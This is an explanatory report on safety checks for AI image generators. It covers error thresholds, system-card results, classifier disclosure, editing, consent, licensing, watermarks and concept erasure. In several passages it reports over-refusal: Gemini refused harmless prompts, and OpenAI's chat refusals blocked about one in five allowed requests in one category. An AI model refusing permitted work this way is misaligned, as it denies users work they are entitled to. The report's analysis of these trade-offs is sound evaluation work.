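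Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Google began restoring images of people that August, with a newer model and at first only for some paying users, according to its *New in Gemini*.

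An output check could have caught some of these errors, since a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform is visible in a single picture. But the check would also have needed the prompt, because the picture is a mistake if the user asked for a typical German soldier and correct if the user asked for a Black actor playing one. OpenAI's rule is to follow an explicit request even when the result is historically inaccurate.

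### Whether to steer the mix

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues against steering, on the grounds that developers who manipulate racial or sexual representation put a social agenda ahead of accuracy. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order limits which large language models federal agencies may buy, but doesn't ban steering by image services. It leaves to later guidance whether the same principles should apply to other kinds of AI.

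Another objection, which doesn't depend on history, is that a company that quietly adjusts the demographic mix is making a political choice for millions of users, who never asked for it and may not notice.

The main argument for steering is that a generator always has some default. OpenAI's model drew 99.2% of its human beings as men without being asked to. That mix came from choices about data and training, whether or not anyone thought about gender when making them, and leaving it alone is also a choice. The defaults may also affect how people judge real people. When Alvero and colleagues asked 570 people to assess job candidates, those who had seen very attractive generated faces gave real candidates lower ratings. That experiment was about beauty, so it is only indirect evidence about the mix of races or genders.

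Gemini's failure is strong evidence against applying the same correction to every prompt, but weak evidence against correcting at all. OpenAI tested its 2025 model on prompts with a fixed answer, such as "the founding fathers", and the people in the images had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. The 2025 model also drew a wider range of people when the prompt didn't specify their demographics. So a service can improve both accuracy and diversity, at least on its own tests. Publishing the demographic target and letting users override it would answer much of the objection about hidden choices. The executive order lets vendors meet its neutrality rule partly by disclosing such judgements.

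### Whether labelling is itself a harm

Counting men and women requires software that classifies people's gender by their appearance. Dong and Wang take the objections to such software seriously. It can misgender people, and even when it is right, it treats gender as something a stranger can read from a face, which undercuts people's authority over their own identity. It also reinforces norms about how men and women should look, and usually offers only two labels.

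They still argue that the labels can produce valid measurements. Someone who walks into a conference hall full of apparent men can reasonably conclude that women are scarce there, without knowing how any individual identifies. Refusing to count would make that kind of discrimination harder to prove. They would allow the labels to be used only when this brings a benefit that no other reasonable method can, and only for conclusions about the whole group.

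Generated pictures are among the easier cases because there is nobody to misgender, although gender labels still reinforce gender norms. If a transgender man uploads his holiday picture to edit it, the service's software could misgender him. A company should therefore run its audits on pictures that it generates itself.

A demographic check should keep the software's scores instead of converting each one to a label. If the software gives each of 100 androgynous figures a 60% chance of being a man, assigning each figure its most likely label counts all 100 as men, while averaging the scores gives an estimate of 60%. The average is the better estimate if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that human labellers would call about 60% of such figures men.

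This defence applies better to audits than to output checks, which assess one picture at a time. A check for degrading treatment can often work without a stored label for each person's race or gender, and a service that doesn't need such labels shouldn't create them.

Audits with only two gender labels also can't detect when a generator leaves out people in between. A generator that drew only conventional men and women, in equal numbers, would get a perfect entropy of 1.

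## Setting the threshold and measuring the whole system

Someone has to choose the score at which a check withholds a picture, whether the check looks for a senator, Elsa or a demeaning caricature. Percentages alone are a poor guide to that choice, so it helps to look at what happens when a large batch of pictures goes through the check.

### One million images

Suppose a service generates one million images, and 0.5% of them show something that its rules forbid. Its output check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. Of the 5,000 forbidden images, the check catches 4,750 and misses 250. It also wrongly blocks 2% of the other 995,000, which is 19,900 images. Only about one in five of the 24,650 blocked images broke the rules.

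The next table shows the effect of changing either the base rate or the threshold. The error rates in the last two rows are invented, but they rise or fall as real error rates usually do.

| | Forbidden | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 19,900 | 19% |
| Base rate of 5% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 19,000 | 71% |
| Base rate of 0.05% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 19,990 | 2% |
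| Lower threshold (recall 99%, false positive rate 10%) | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99,500 | 5% |
| Higher threshold (recall 80%, false positive rate 0.2%) | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 67% |

The base rate hardly affects the number of wrongly blocked images, because most images are acceptable in every case. An acceptable image has the same 2% chance of being blocked whether abuse on the service is common or almost absent. But when abuse is rare, a flagged image is much less likely to be a real violation, so a company can't assume that the precision a vendor measured on other traffic will hold on the company's own traffic.

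A low error rate can also produce many errors on a large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, or more than half a billion a day. At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block more than half a million acceptable images a day.

### Weighing one error against the other

Which of the three thresholds is best depends on how much worse it is to show a forbidden picture than to block an acceptable one. Call that ratio r. If each wrong block costs one unit, the total cost is

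cost = r × missed images + wrongly blocked images

For sexual images of real people, where a miss can do lasting harm, r might be 1,000. For fan art, where money can make up for a miss, it might be only 2.

| Threshold | Cost for sexual images, r = 1,000 | Cost for fan art, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 149,500 | 99,600 |
| Starting case | 269,900 | 20,400 |
| Higher | 1,001,990 | 3,990 |

Mistakes do the least total harm with the lower threshold for sexual images and with the higher threshold for fan art, so using a single threshold for both would work badly for at least one of them.

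Nobody can measure r exactly, but a rough value is often enough. In this example, the lower threshold is best when r is above about 400, the higher one when r is below about 24, and the starting one in between. Someone who puts r at 500 and someone who puts it at 5,000 would disagree about how bad these images are but choose the same threshold. These cutoffs depend on the base rate. If only 0.05% of images were forbidden, r would have to be about 4,000 before the lower threshold was worth its extra wrong blocks.

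A company also has to decide whose losses to count. One that considers only its own exposure to copyright damages will choose a lower threshold for characters than one that also considers what its users lose when it blocks their images.

### What a score of 50% means

If a detector's score were the true probability p that a picture is forbidden, the same reasoning would give the threshold directly. The service should block a picture when

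p > 1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is about 0.1% for sexual images and 33% for fan art. The first figure is so low because it comes from treating one miss as being as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks.

Scores are seldom true probabilities. OpenAI's moderation model, which is free for developers, accepts text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, so a developer can set a strict threshold for one category and a loose one for another. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer wanted to do this but didn't know whether a sexual score of 50% meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. A reply suggested that OpenAI publish the score that triggers its own flag. That would help, but the developer would still need to label some of their own pictures to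 learn what each score means for them.

The base rate also affects what a detector's scores mean. Suppose engineers adjust the scores on a test set that is half forbidden pictures, so that half of the pictures scoring 50% are forbidden. In traffic where only 0.5% of pictures are forbidden, a picture with that score has a 0.5% chance of being forbidden, and a picture scoring 90% has about a 4% chance. A team that read the scores as probabilities for that traffic would block far too many pictures.

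Some rules also need two detectors. A check for realistic sexual images might combine a nudity detector with one for photorealistic people, and block a picture only if both flag it. If each catches 95% of the relevant pictures and their misses are independent, the pair catches about 90%. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes a similar weakness in tools that combine nudity detection with age estimation to find child sexual abuse material. These tools can miss abuse when the nudity isn't explicit or the child's face isn't visible.

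### OpenAI's trade-off in 2025

OpenAI's figures from March 2025 are no longer current, but they still show the downside of an extra layer unusually clearly. The results for erotic content come from a larger test, again run with and without refusals by the chat model. In the next table, "safe" is the share of cases in which the system didn't produce a violating picture, and "accepted" is the share of allowed requests that it didn't refuse.

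| Test prompts | Checks only: safe / accepted | With chat refusals: safe / accepted |
|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 0.955 / 0.941 | 0.971 / 0.856 |
| Generated automatically | 0.969 / 0.899 | 0.975 / 0.830 |
| Based on real-world use | 0.929 / 0.996 | 0.932 / 0.993 |

Chat refusals cut unsafe results on the human testers' prompts from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If both rates cover the same number of prompts, the system wrongly refused about five more requests for every violating picture it prevented. The figure was more than eleven on the automatic prompts.

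Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on r, and no single value of r suits every subject. For violent, abusive and hateful images, chat refusals raised safe handling of the human testers' prompts from 0.914 to 0.952 but lowered correct acceptance from 0.917 to 0.795. The system then refused about one in five of the requests it should have accepted, which could include legitimate requests from someone designing material for a war museum.

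Over-refusal was lower on the real-world prompts, with less than 1% of allowed requests refused either way. But these prompts also gave the worst safety result, with about 7% of cases unsafe. OpenAI described them as representative of production but drew them from across its safety categories, so they probably included many more risky requests than ordinary traffic does. The 7% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules.

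### The results for ChatGPT Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and for the previous version, all on the same adversarial prompts.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

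The drop from 1.64% to 1.09%, about a third, isn't statistically significant, and neither is the difference in any single policy category. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which takes only the prompts on which two versions had different outcomes and calculates how often chance would split them so unevenly. Sunburst may well be safer than its predecessor, but this test can't establish that. The rise in safe pictures was significant, so the new models did turn more bad requests into harmless pictures.

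Some of the categories are small. For sexual content, where a miss does the most harm, the share of forbidden pictures shown was 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0. Those percentages fit one, two and four failures in a set of 193 prompts. If the set is that size, Sunburst's single failure is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

The card is even less informative about the output check itself, because its "blocked" column combines requests stopped before generation with pictures stopped afterwards. For Sunburst, the checks stopped about 95% of the attempts that didn't end in a safe picture. The output check's recall could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every block happened before generation, to about 95%, if every block happened after.

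OpenAI had given the missing figures in April, in its card for Images 2.0. It tested the normal mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before drawing. In both, it generated a picture for every prompt and then measured what each layer would have caught.

| | Normal mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
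| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures that got past both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Violating pictures got through at almost the same overall rate in both modes. In thinking mode, the checks missed about three times as large a share of the violations, but the model drew fewer violating pictures, which offset the difference. The last row alone therefore makes the checks look equally effective in both modes when they were not.

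In the April figures, the output check's recall was 87% on the full set but lower on the forbidden pictures that the prompt layer would have let through. In normal mode, it caught 129 of those 156, or 83%. The prompt layer removes many of the obvious cases, so the forbidden pictures that reach the output check tend to be harder to catch. There are also fewer of them, which will usually lower the check's precision.

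A grader model decided which pictures counted as violations, using the consensus of ten judgements. Repeating the judgement reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the grader and the safety model fail to recognise the same people. Both could miss a fake of a county councillor, for example, and the picture would then count as safe, making the measured recall too high.

Comparing one card with another is risky too. In April, 0.87% of test prompts for Images 2.0 in normal mode produced a forbidden picture that passed the checks. The September figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, but the prompts or the grading may have changed, so the increase doesn't show that the older system got worse.

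The September card has little data on real people or copyrighted characters. Compromising depictions of real people are counted in the mixed "other" category, where the rate was 1.64% for Sunburst, 1.53% for Flare and 2.08% for Images 2.0. Copyrighted characters have no category. The card also omits over-refusal, which OpenAI had reported eighteen months earlier, so a stricter threshold could improve every safety number in the card, and readers would not see how many more acceptable requests were blocked.

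OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The September results therefore describe the previous version.

### What developers disclose about their detectors

OpenAI has disclosed more about a different detector, a classifier for child sexual abuse material that it released on 16 November and that other organisations can apply to use. The accompanying model card (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on tests with prepared data, precision in live use, performance by demographic group, partners' tests and known limitations. Most of these sections would also suit a model card for an output check.

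Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one would flag 520, so each flag would be about 1.9 times as likely to be right. That is a large gain for reviewers, but the comparison doesn't show how often either tool's flags are right. Precision could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%.

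The partners' results need the same care because they measure different things. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which roughly measures precision at a high threshold. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one kind of picture. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.

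The most valuable disclosure is the classifier's recall by racial group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. An overall figure could easily have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the test images were tagged as showing Black children and recall was 88% for the rest, overall recall would still be about 85%.

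Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers do better. They think fear of criticism and liability is a major reason. That fear is understandable, since the first company to disclose a weakness gets the press coverage for it, but customers can't compensate for a weakness they don't know about.

Most descriptions of safeguards are less useful for setting a threshold. X's annual risk reports left out Grok entirely. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from a company that makes video and image generators, lists its layers: comparison of uploads with known abuse material, a classifier for new material, and further classifiers for attempts to create it. The list doesn't show how often those layers fail. Google Cloud's separate error codes for prompts and finished images are somewhat more helpful,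 because a developer can count how often each stage blocks a request. But the developer never sees the withheld picture, and so can't tell whether the block was right.

### A test plan

A company testing its own check has access to all the pictures, including those users never saw. It should start with a random sample of ordinary traffic, because any set of prompts written for a test will have the wrong base rate. The sample has to include pictures that the check passed, because the misses are among them.

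In the batch of one million, the check passes 975,350 images, of which only 250, or about one in 3,900, are forbidden. A reviewer who labelled 1,000 passed images at random would have a 77% chance of finding no forbidden images. It is more efficient to label a larger share of the images that scored just below the threshold than of the rest, then correct for the difference. If reviewers label one in ten of the near misses and one in 1,000 of the others, each forbidden image found in the first group counts as ten and each one in the second as 1,000. A single find in the second group can greatly change the estimate, so the company should report a range.

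To measure over-refusal, reviewers should also label a sample of the blocked requests. A request blocked by the prompt check has no image to label, but the company can generate one internally and run every layer on it, as OpenAI did in April. This also lets the company measure the output check's recall separately from the prompt check's. It should not do this for material that is illegal to create.

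The labels themselves need testing. If a careful reviewer wrongly marks 1% of the acceptable images in a set of one million as forbidden, that produces 9,950 false labels, about twice the number of images that really are forbidden. Requiring two reviewers to agree that an image is forbidden would cut the false labels to about 100 if their mistakes were independent, and a third person could settle disagreements. The company should publish how often reviewers disagreed, because a detector is unlikely to apply a rule consistently if trained people can't. Some violations will be impossible for any reviewer to recognize. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users could harass someone with pictures whose meaning only the target would understand.

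Random traffic contains few of the hardest cases, so the company also needs separate test sets for them. One should contain close lookalikes, such as the moustached plumbers that several models misidentified in the five-character benchmark. The company should keep these results separate from those for ordinary pictures, because the false positive rate could be 50% on lookalikes and 0.5% on ordinary pictures, and an average would not accurately describe either group.

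Another set should cover obscure characters and people who aren't famous. Volunteers can supply photographs and consent to the service generating harmless pictures of them, and testers can compare the results with those for celebrities. If the check uses a face gallery, the test gallery should be as large as the real one, because a larger gallery produces more false matches. Nobody should make sexual images of the volunteers. A rule that blocks every realistic sexual picture doesn't depend on identity, so testers can try it on pictures of invented adults.

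Every set should be large enough to give results by group. With 100 forbidden pictures for each group and a recall of about 85%, the margin of error is 7 percentage points. A sample of that size would reveal a gap as large as the one in OpenAI's abuse classifier but could easily miss a gap of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,225 pictures per group.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the image generator, the detector, the detector's instructions or the written rules. A change to the generator alone can alter the results. The image layer's recall for Images 2.0 was more than ten points lower in thinking mode than in normal mode, so testing only the normal mode would have overstated recall in thinking mode. Determined users also adapt to filters, so last year's test set will make a check look better than it is. Keeping part of the set fixed allows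 a fair comparison between versions, and adding fresh samples from current traffic shows whether the threshold still suits what people are making.

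## Acting on a flag and choosing the controls around it

A service needs other responses to a flagged picture besides blocking it, because the score may be doubtful or the picture may be acceptable for a reason that isn't visible in it.

### Five responses to a flag

| Response | Error it handles best | Main cost | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the picture | A miss that would do lasting harm | Users lose some acceptable pictures | Low, if the service deletes the picture at once |
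| Ask the user for context | A false alarm caused by a missing fact | A delay, and the answer may be untrue | Moderate, because users must reveal a purpose or a contract |
| Edit the picture | A forbidden detail in an otherwise acceptable picture | Several seconds of computing, and a result the user didn't request | Low, if all the models run on the service's own computers |
| Send it to a person | A doubtful case that models judge badly | Wages and waiting | High, because a stranger sees the picture |
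| Show it and log it | A false alarm where a miss would do little harm | Some forbidden pictures reach users | High, because the service stores pictures linked to accounts |

Blocking suits sexual images of real people because a missed image does so much harm, and it needn't stop many acceptable images. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the second version of its video generator, reports results for sexual content that uses someone's likeness. The output checks stopped 98.4% of the forbidden videos and passed 97.6% of the acceptable ones. The prompts came from testers trying to break the rules, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

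Asking for context works best when the service can check the answer. For example, when Google's system rejected a developer's licensed artist, the developer could have supplied the contract. Asking what a picture is for is less useful, because someone making a neo-Nazi leaflet can claim to be a history teacher.

People can often judge a doubtful image better than the model that flagged it, but they can review only a small share of flags. In the starting case of one million images, the check flagged 24,650. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 205 hours. If a service flagged the same share of 4 billion images a week, it would need roughly 20,000 full-time reviewers. Human review makes more sense for appeals and a sample of doubtful scores than for every flag. Users should also know that a person may review their images, since someone who uploads a photograph of a surgical scar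 may not expect a stranger to see it.

When fan art is a doubtful case, a service can show the picture and log it. A log can also reveal a pattern that no single picture shows. One edit of a classmate crying may be a joke, but thirty edits of the same photograph in a week probably aren't. OpenAI already uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of biological misuse in ChatGPT Images 2.5, and it suspends some accounts that keep misusing the service. Logs can leak, so a service should keep only what it needs and delete it after a fixed time.

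### Editing out the forbidden part

ReVision is a system that replaces forbidden content in a finished picture and leaves the rest alone. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *REVISION*, describe how it works:

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash in the main tests, compares the picture with a written policy. For each violation it returns a label, a description of the forbidden content (such as "image of ironman"), a safe replacement ("image of random robot"), the words that mark the difference, and a box around the figure.
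2. An existing editing program, LOCATEdit, estimates which parts of the picture correspond to those words and redraws them to fit the replacement.
3. A gate confines the redrawing to the box. If M is the area that the editor would change and G is the area inside the box, the system changes only M ∧ G, the area that belongs to both.

The gate matters when a picture contains several figures. Without it, an edit meant for Brad Pitt also changed the man next to him. The researchers measured unwanted changes outside the boxes with LPIPS, a score that is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they look more different. In pictures with several figures, the gate cut the score from 0.166 to 0.058. The score doesn't cover damage inside a box, such as a change to a dog that Iron Man is holding.

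The researchers tested the system on 100 pictures of ten copyrighted characters. A model acting as judge detected a character in every original. After editing, it still identified the particular character in two pictures, one of Captain America and one of Spider-Man, giving a specific-identity score of 0.02. It still found some kind of character in 15 of the pictures, including half of the Spider-Man ones, but mostly described it in general terms such as "superhero" or "mouse character". The researchers call the results non-infringing, but a recognition score can't establish that.

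The system can edit only what it detects. On the researchers' set of 800 pictures, it detected 99.8% of the copyrighted characters but only 82.9% of the public figures. If every miss showed a recognisable politician or actor, about one in six pictures of public figures would reach the user unchanged. Some of the misses may not have been errors, because the labels came from the prompts and nobody checked whether the generator had drawn a good likeness.

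Detection took a median of 7.2 seconds, and each edit added another one or two seconds. That is slow for a service that generates pictures in a few seconds. A smaller model on the researchers' own hardware took 1.6 seconds but detected only 60.4% of the public figures.

Whether editing a flagged picture is better for users than blocking it depends on where the picture came from. If a user types "a plumber" and the check wrongly flags the result as a senator, replacing one invented face with another does little harm. But the same mistake on a user's uploaded photograph of his father would replace his father's face with a stranger's. A service should therefore tell users when it has edited a picture, and should probably block rather than edit when it suspects that an uploaded photograph shows a forbidden face.

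### A low score and a human viewer

The score of 0.02 reflects one model's judgement, and people might still recognise the characters.

Singh and colleagues also showed 35 students 18 original pictures and 18 edited ones. The students recognised the forbidden content in about 96% of judgements of the originals and 15.4% of judgements of the edited pictures. Leaving out vague answers such as "superhero" reduced the second figure to 10.2%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 0.02, because the students' pictures also covered public figures, nudity, weapons, and smoking or alcohol. The sample was also small enough that two edited pictures that everybody recognised would alone have produced a figure of 11%. Still, people recognised forbidden content after editing often enough that a service shouldn't rely on the automated score alone.

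Viewers can recognize a person from evidence that a detector ignores. Suppose the service replaces the face of Senator Verrick, the invented politician, but keeps his white quiff, his walking stick and the statehouse behind him. A matcher that compares only faces may find no match, but voters in his state would still know who the picture was meant to show. A low score from a celebrity detector also doesn't show that an edit worked if the person is a county councillor, because the score would have been near zero before the edit too.

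If the service keeps editing an image until its score falls below a threshold, it will sometimes stop at a version that still shows the person or character but that the detector no longer recognizes. Checking the result with a different detector reduces this risk, though both detectors can miss the same likeness.

Detectors can also flag a likeness that people don't see. In tests of *VisualErase*, a method that removed Taylor Swift from an image model, GIPHY's celebrity detector identified her in eight pictures in which the researchers saw no trace of her. The researchers had an interest in seeing none, so the judgment of independent viewers would have been more convincing. A service that edits likenesses should ask people who know the person or character to name anyone they recognise, without telling them whom to look for.

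### Consent from enrolment

None of these responses can show whether the person in a picture agreed to appear in it. A service can find out by asking that person beforehand, as OpenAI did with Sora 2.

When the Sora app opened in September 2025, users could enrol their own likeness through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) explains that users had to follow instructions to prove who they were, which made it harder to enrol somebody else. They could then let friends put them in videos. According to OpenAI, only they decided who could use their likeness, and they could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* adds that they could delete those videos.

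Under this arrangement, the output check no longer depended on guessing whether a person would object, because the system blocked real people unless they had enrolled. OpenAI still ran classifiers on videos of enrolled people to catch nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. That makes sense, because someone who lets a friend make a video of her on a skateboard hasn't agreed to appear in a fake investment advertisement.

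Enrolment can't cover dead people, because they can't agree or object. OpenAI acted on outlandish videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). A service that relies on enrolment therefore needs a separate rule for dead people and must decide who may speak for them. If someone who enrolled later withdraws permission, the service can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

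OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It also planned to delete users' data. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products, so the closure isn't evidence that enrolment failed. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return. OpenAI planned to hand it to a film-tools start-up whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, but the two sides hadn't agreed terms, according to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026).

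The closure exposes a weakness of enrolment, which is that the records belong to one company. A person who had set her permissions on Sora would have to set them again on the next service.

### Permission from licences

For characters, the missing fact is usually whether the owner has given permission, and a licence can supply it.

In December 2025, Disney announced a three-year agreement to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for short videos in Sora and for pictures in ChatGPT. The characters included Mickey Mouse, Cinderella and Darth Vader. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

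Even with such a licence, OpenAI would have needed an output check. The agreement covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded actors' likenesses and voices. It listed Han Solo among the characters available in animated or illustrated form. The licence would therefore have allowed a cartoon Han Solo but not a realistic one with Harrison Ford's face. The check would have had to identify the character, the style and any likeness of the actor.

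The agreement ended before any of this could be tested at length. When it was announced in 2025, the companies still had to negotiate the definitive contracts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI said it would close Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. The 2025 announcement therefore gives OpenAI no reason to let through a picture of Elsa today.

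In August 2026, Disney made a different kind of deal, agreeing to let TikTok creators use material from hundreds of its films (毕, 2026, *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”*). That permission doesn't extend to other services.

For each character on its licence list, the service should therefore record who may use the character, in what style, for what purpose and until when. A fan who is allowed to share a video of Elsa may not have permission to print her on T-shirts. The service can automatically enforce the dates and the list of permitted accounts, but it can't see what happens to a picture after the user downloads it.

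### Removal after publication

Some harm begins only when a user publishes a picture. An output check may pass a picture of a classmate in a coffin because it resembles a Halloween card, and the service will learn of the harm only if somebody reports it.

OpenAI was well placed to act on reports about Sora videos because it ran both the generator and the feed where people watched them. Viewers could report a video in the app. OpenAI also used automation and human review to find patterns of misuse, and it could remove a video or penalise the user. It notified users of these decisions and let them respond. This matters because people can misuse reports. A politician might report a lawful parody as a violation of his privacy, and the person who made it should be able to object.

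The operator of an image generator without a feed can do less, because once a user posts the picture elsewhere, the person shown has to contact the site that hosts it. That site may have a legal duty to remove the picture, as American platforms do with intimate images. The operator can still delete its own copy, suspend the account, and block anyone from uploading the same source photograph again. Tools that match copies of known files can do this blocking without identifying a face.

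Removing an image always comes after some of the damage is done. Removal is a reasonable main control for unflattering cartoons, since many complaints about them will be unfounded. For sexual images it is only a backup, because the victim's classmates may see the picture within minutes.

### Marks of origin

A newspaper that receives a picture of a senator taking an envelope of cash needs to know whether it came from a camera or an image generator. Generators can mark their pictures to help with this.

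OpenAI marks images from ChatGPT Images 2.5 in two ways. The first is metadata that follows an industry standard called C2PA. It records the picture's origin and is stored in the file with a cryptographic signature, so anyone with the right software can tell whether the record has been altered. The second is SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind that makes small changes to the pixels. A messaging app may discard the metadata when it compresses a picture, but the watermark is more likely to survive. Sora's downloaded videos also carried a visible moving watermark, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to the app.

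A valid mark shows that a particular service made the picture, but not that the picture is acceptable. The same mark would appear on the licensed toy designer's picture of Elsa, the T-shirt seller's picture of her, and a sexual fake. A missing mark doesn't prove that a photograph is genuine, because some generators don't add marks and some files lose them. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no single solution to provenance.

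Like visible labels, marks mainly help against images of events that never happened. They can also support removal, since a service that recognises its own mark on an image can look for the account responsible.

### Removing a person or character from the model

A company can also try to make its image model unable to draw a particular person or character, which researchers call concept erasure. Engineers usually do this by training the finished model a little further, so that a request for that person or character produces something else.

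To remove Taylor Swift from an image model, *VisualErase* took 50 pictures of her and replaced her face in each with an invented woman's, keeping the pose, clothes and scene. Image models of this kind learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. The researchers added noise to the original pictures and trained the model to turn them into the edited versions, both with and without the text prompt. They also penalised the model for changing how it handled the edited pictures, to protect its other abilities.

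Han and Li used rewards instead, mainly to remove nudity. Their model received a reward of

R = λ₁ × safety + λ₂ × alignment

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The safety score came from a nudity classifier. The alignment score measured how well the picture fitted a caption from which software had deleted sexual words, and how well it fitted "a photo of person wearing cloth". Without the second score, the model could have earned a high reward by drawing something safe but irrelevant.

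Both studies mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so they are weak evidence about current generators. Han and Li report that their method also works on the larger Stable Diffusion XL but would need changes to work on Flux. The *VisualErase* tests covered only Van Gogh's style, one celebrity and nudity, not a list of thousands of characters.

Removal can work well on that small scale. With ordinary prompts, the celebrity detector's recognition rate for Taylor Swift fell from 100% to 0%. To check for damage, the researchers compared generated everyday scenes with real photographs using FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ (lower is better). FID went from 14.0 to 13.8 after they removed Taylor Swift, so they found no overall loss of quality. It rose to 15.5 after they removed nudity, and to 31.1 with an older method, SalUn.

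An average over everyday scenes can hide narrower damage. After one blonde singer is removed, a model might still draw kitchens and buses perfectly but no longer be able to draw other blonde singers. Han and Li tested whether removing nudity from a model also affected its ability to draw celebrities. With their own method, the detector recognised the right person 90.7% of the time. Two earlier methods, MACE and Co-Erasing, left the model unable to draw the celebrities recognisably. Han and Li also found that some methods for removing Van Gogh's style changed pictures in the style of Picasso.

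Removal has trouble with uploaded photographs too, because the photograph can supply the content that was removed from the model. When Han and Li gave models nude pictures to edit, five earlier methods produced safe results 8% to 29% of the time, while Han and Li's own method did so 96.4% of the time. An uploaded photograph of a councillor likewise supplies a face that the model never learned, so there was nothing to remove.

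Removal also applies to everyone who uses the model. If a company removes Elsa from the model, a licensed toy designer and a parodist with a good claim to fair use can't generate her either. With an output check, the company can exempt an account or reverse a decision the same day. Removal therefore suits content that no user should get, but it suits characters and politicians much less well.

### Models that anyone can run

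Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download the model. Someone who runs such an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out any output check, so these checks can be enforced only on hosted services. ReVision, for example, runs on the provider's servers, between the generator and the user, so it doesn't screen images that people generate on their own computers.

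This limit is large in practice. For example, perfect checks at every hosted service would not have blocked most of the 4chan material. A company that offers an open-weight model through a website can still check the output, because it controls what the user receives.

Other controls can apply in some cases where output checking does not. Concept removal remains in effect when the weights are copied, although a determined person can restore the concept by training the model on new pictures of the person or character. A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data before publishing the weights. Sites that distribute add-on models can refuse those built to depict a particular person, and social networks can remove the pictures when they appear. Enrolment and licence records have no effect on a private computer unless its owner chooses to check them.
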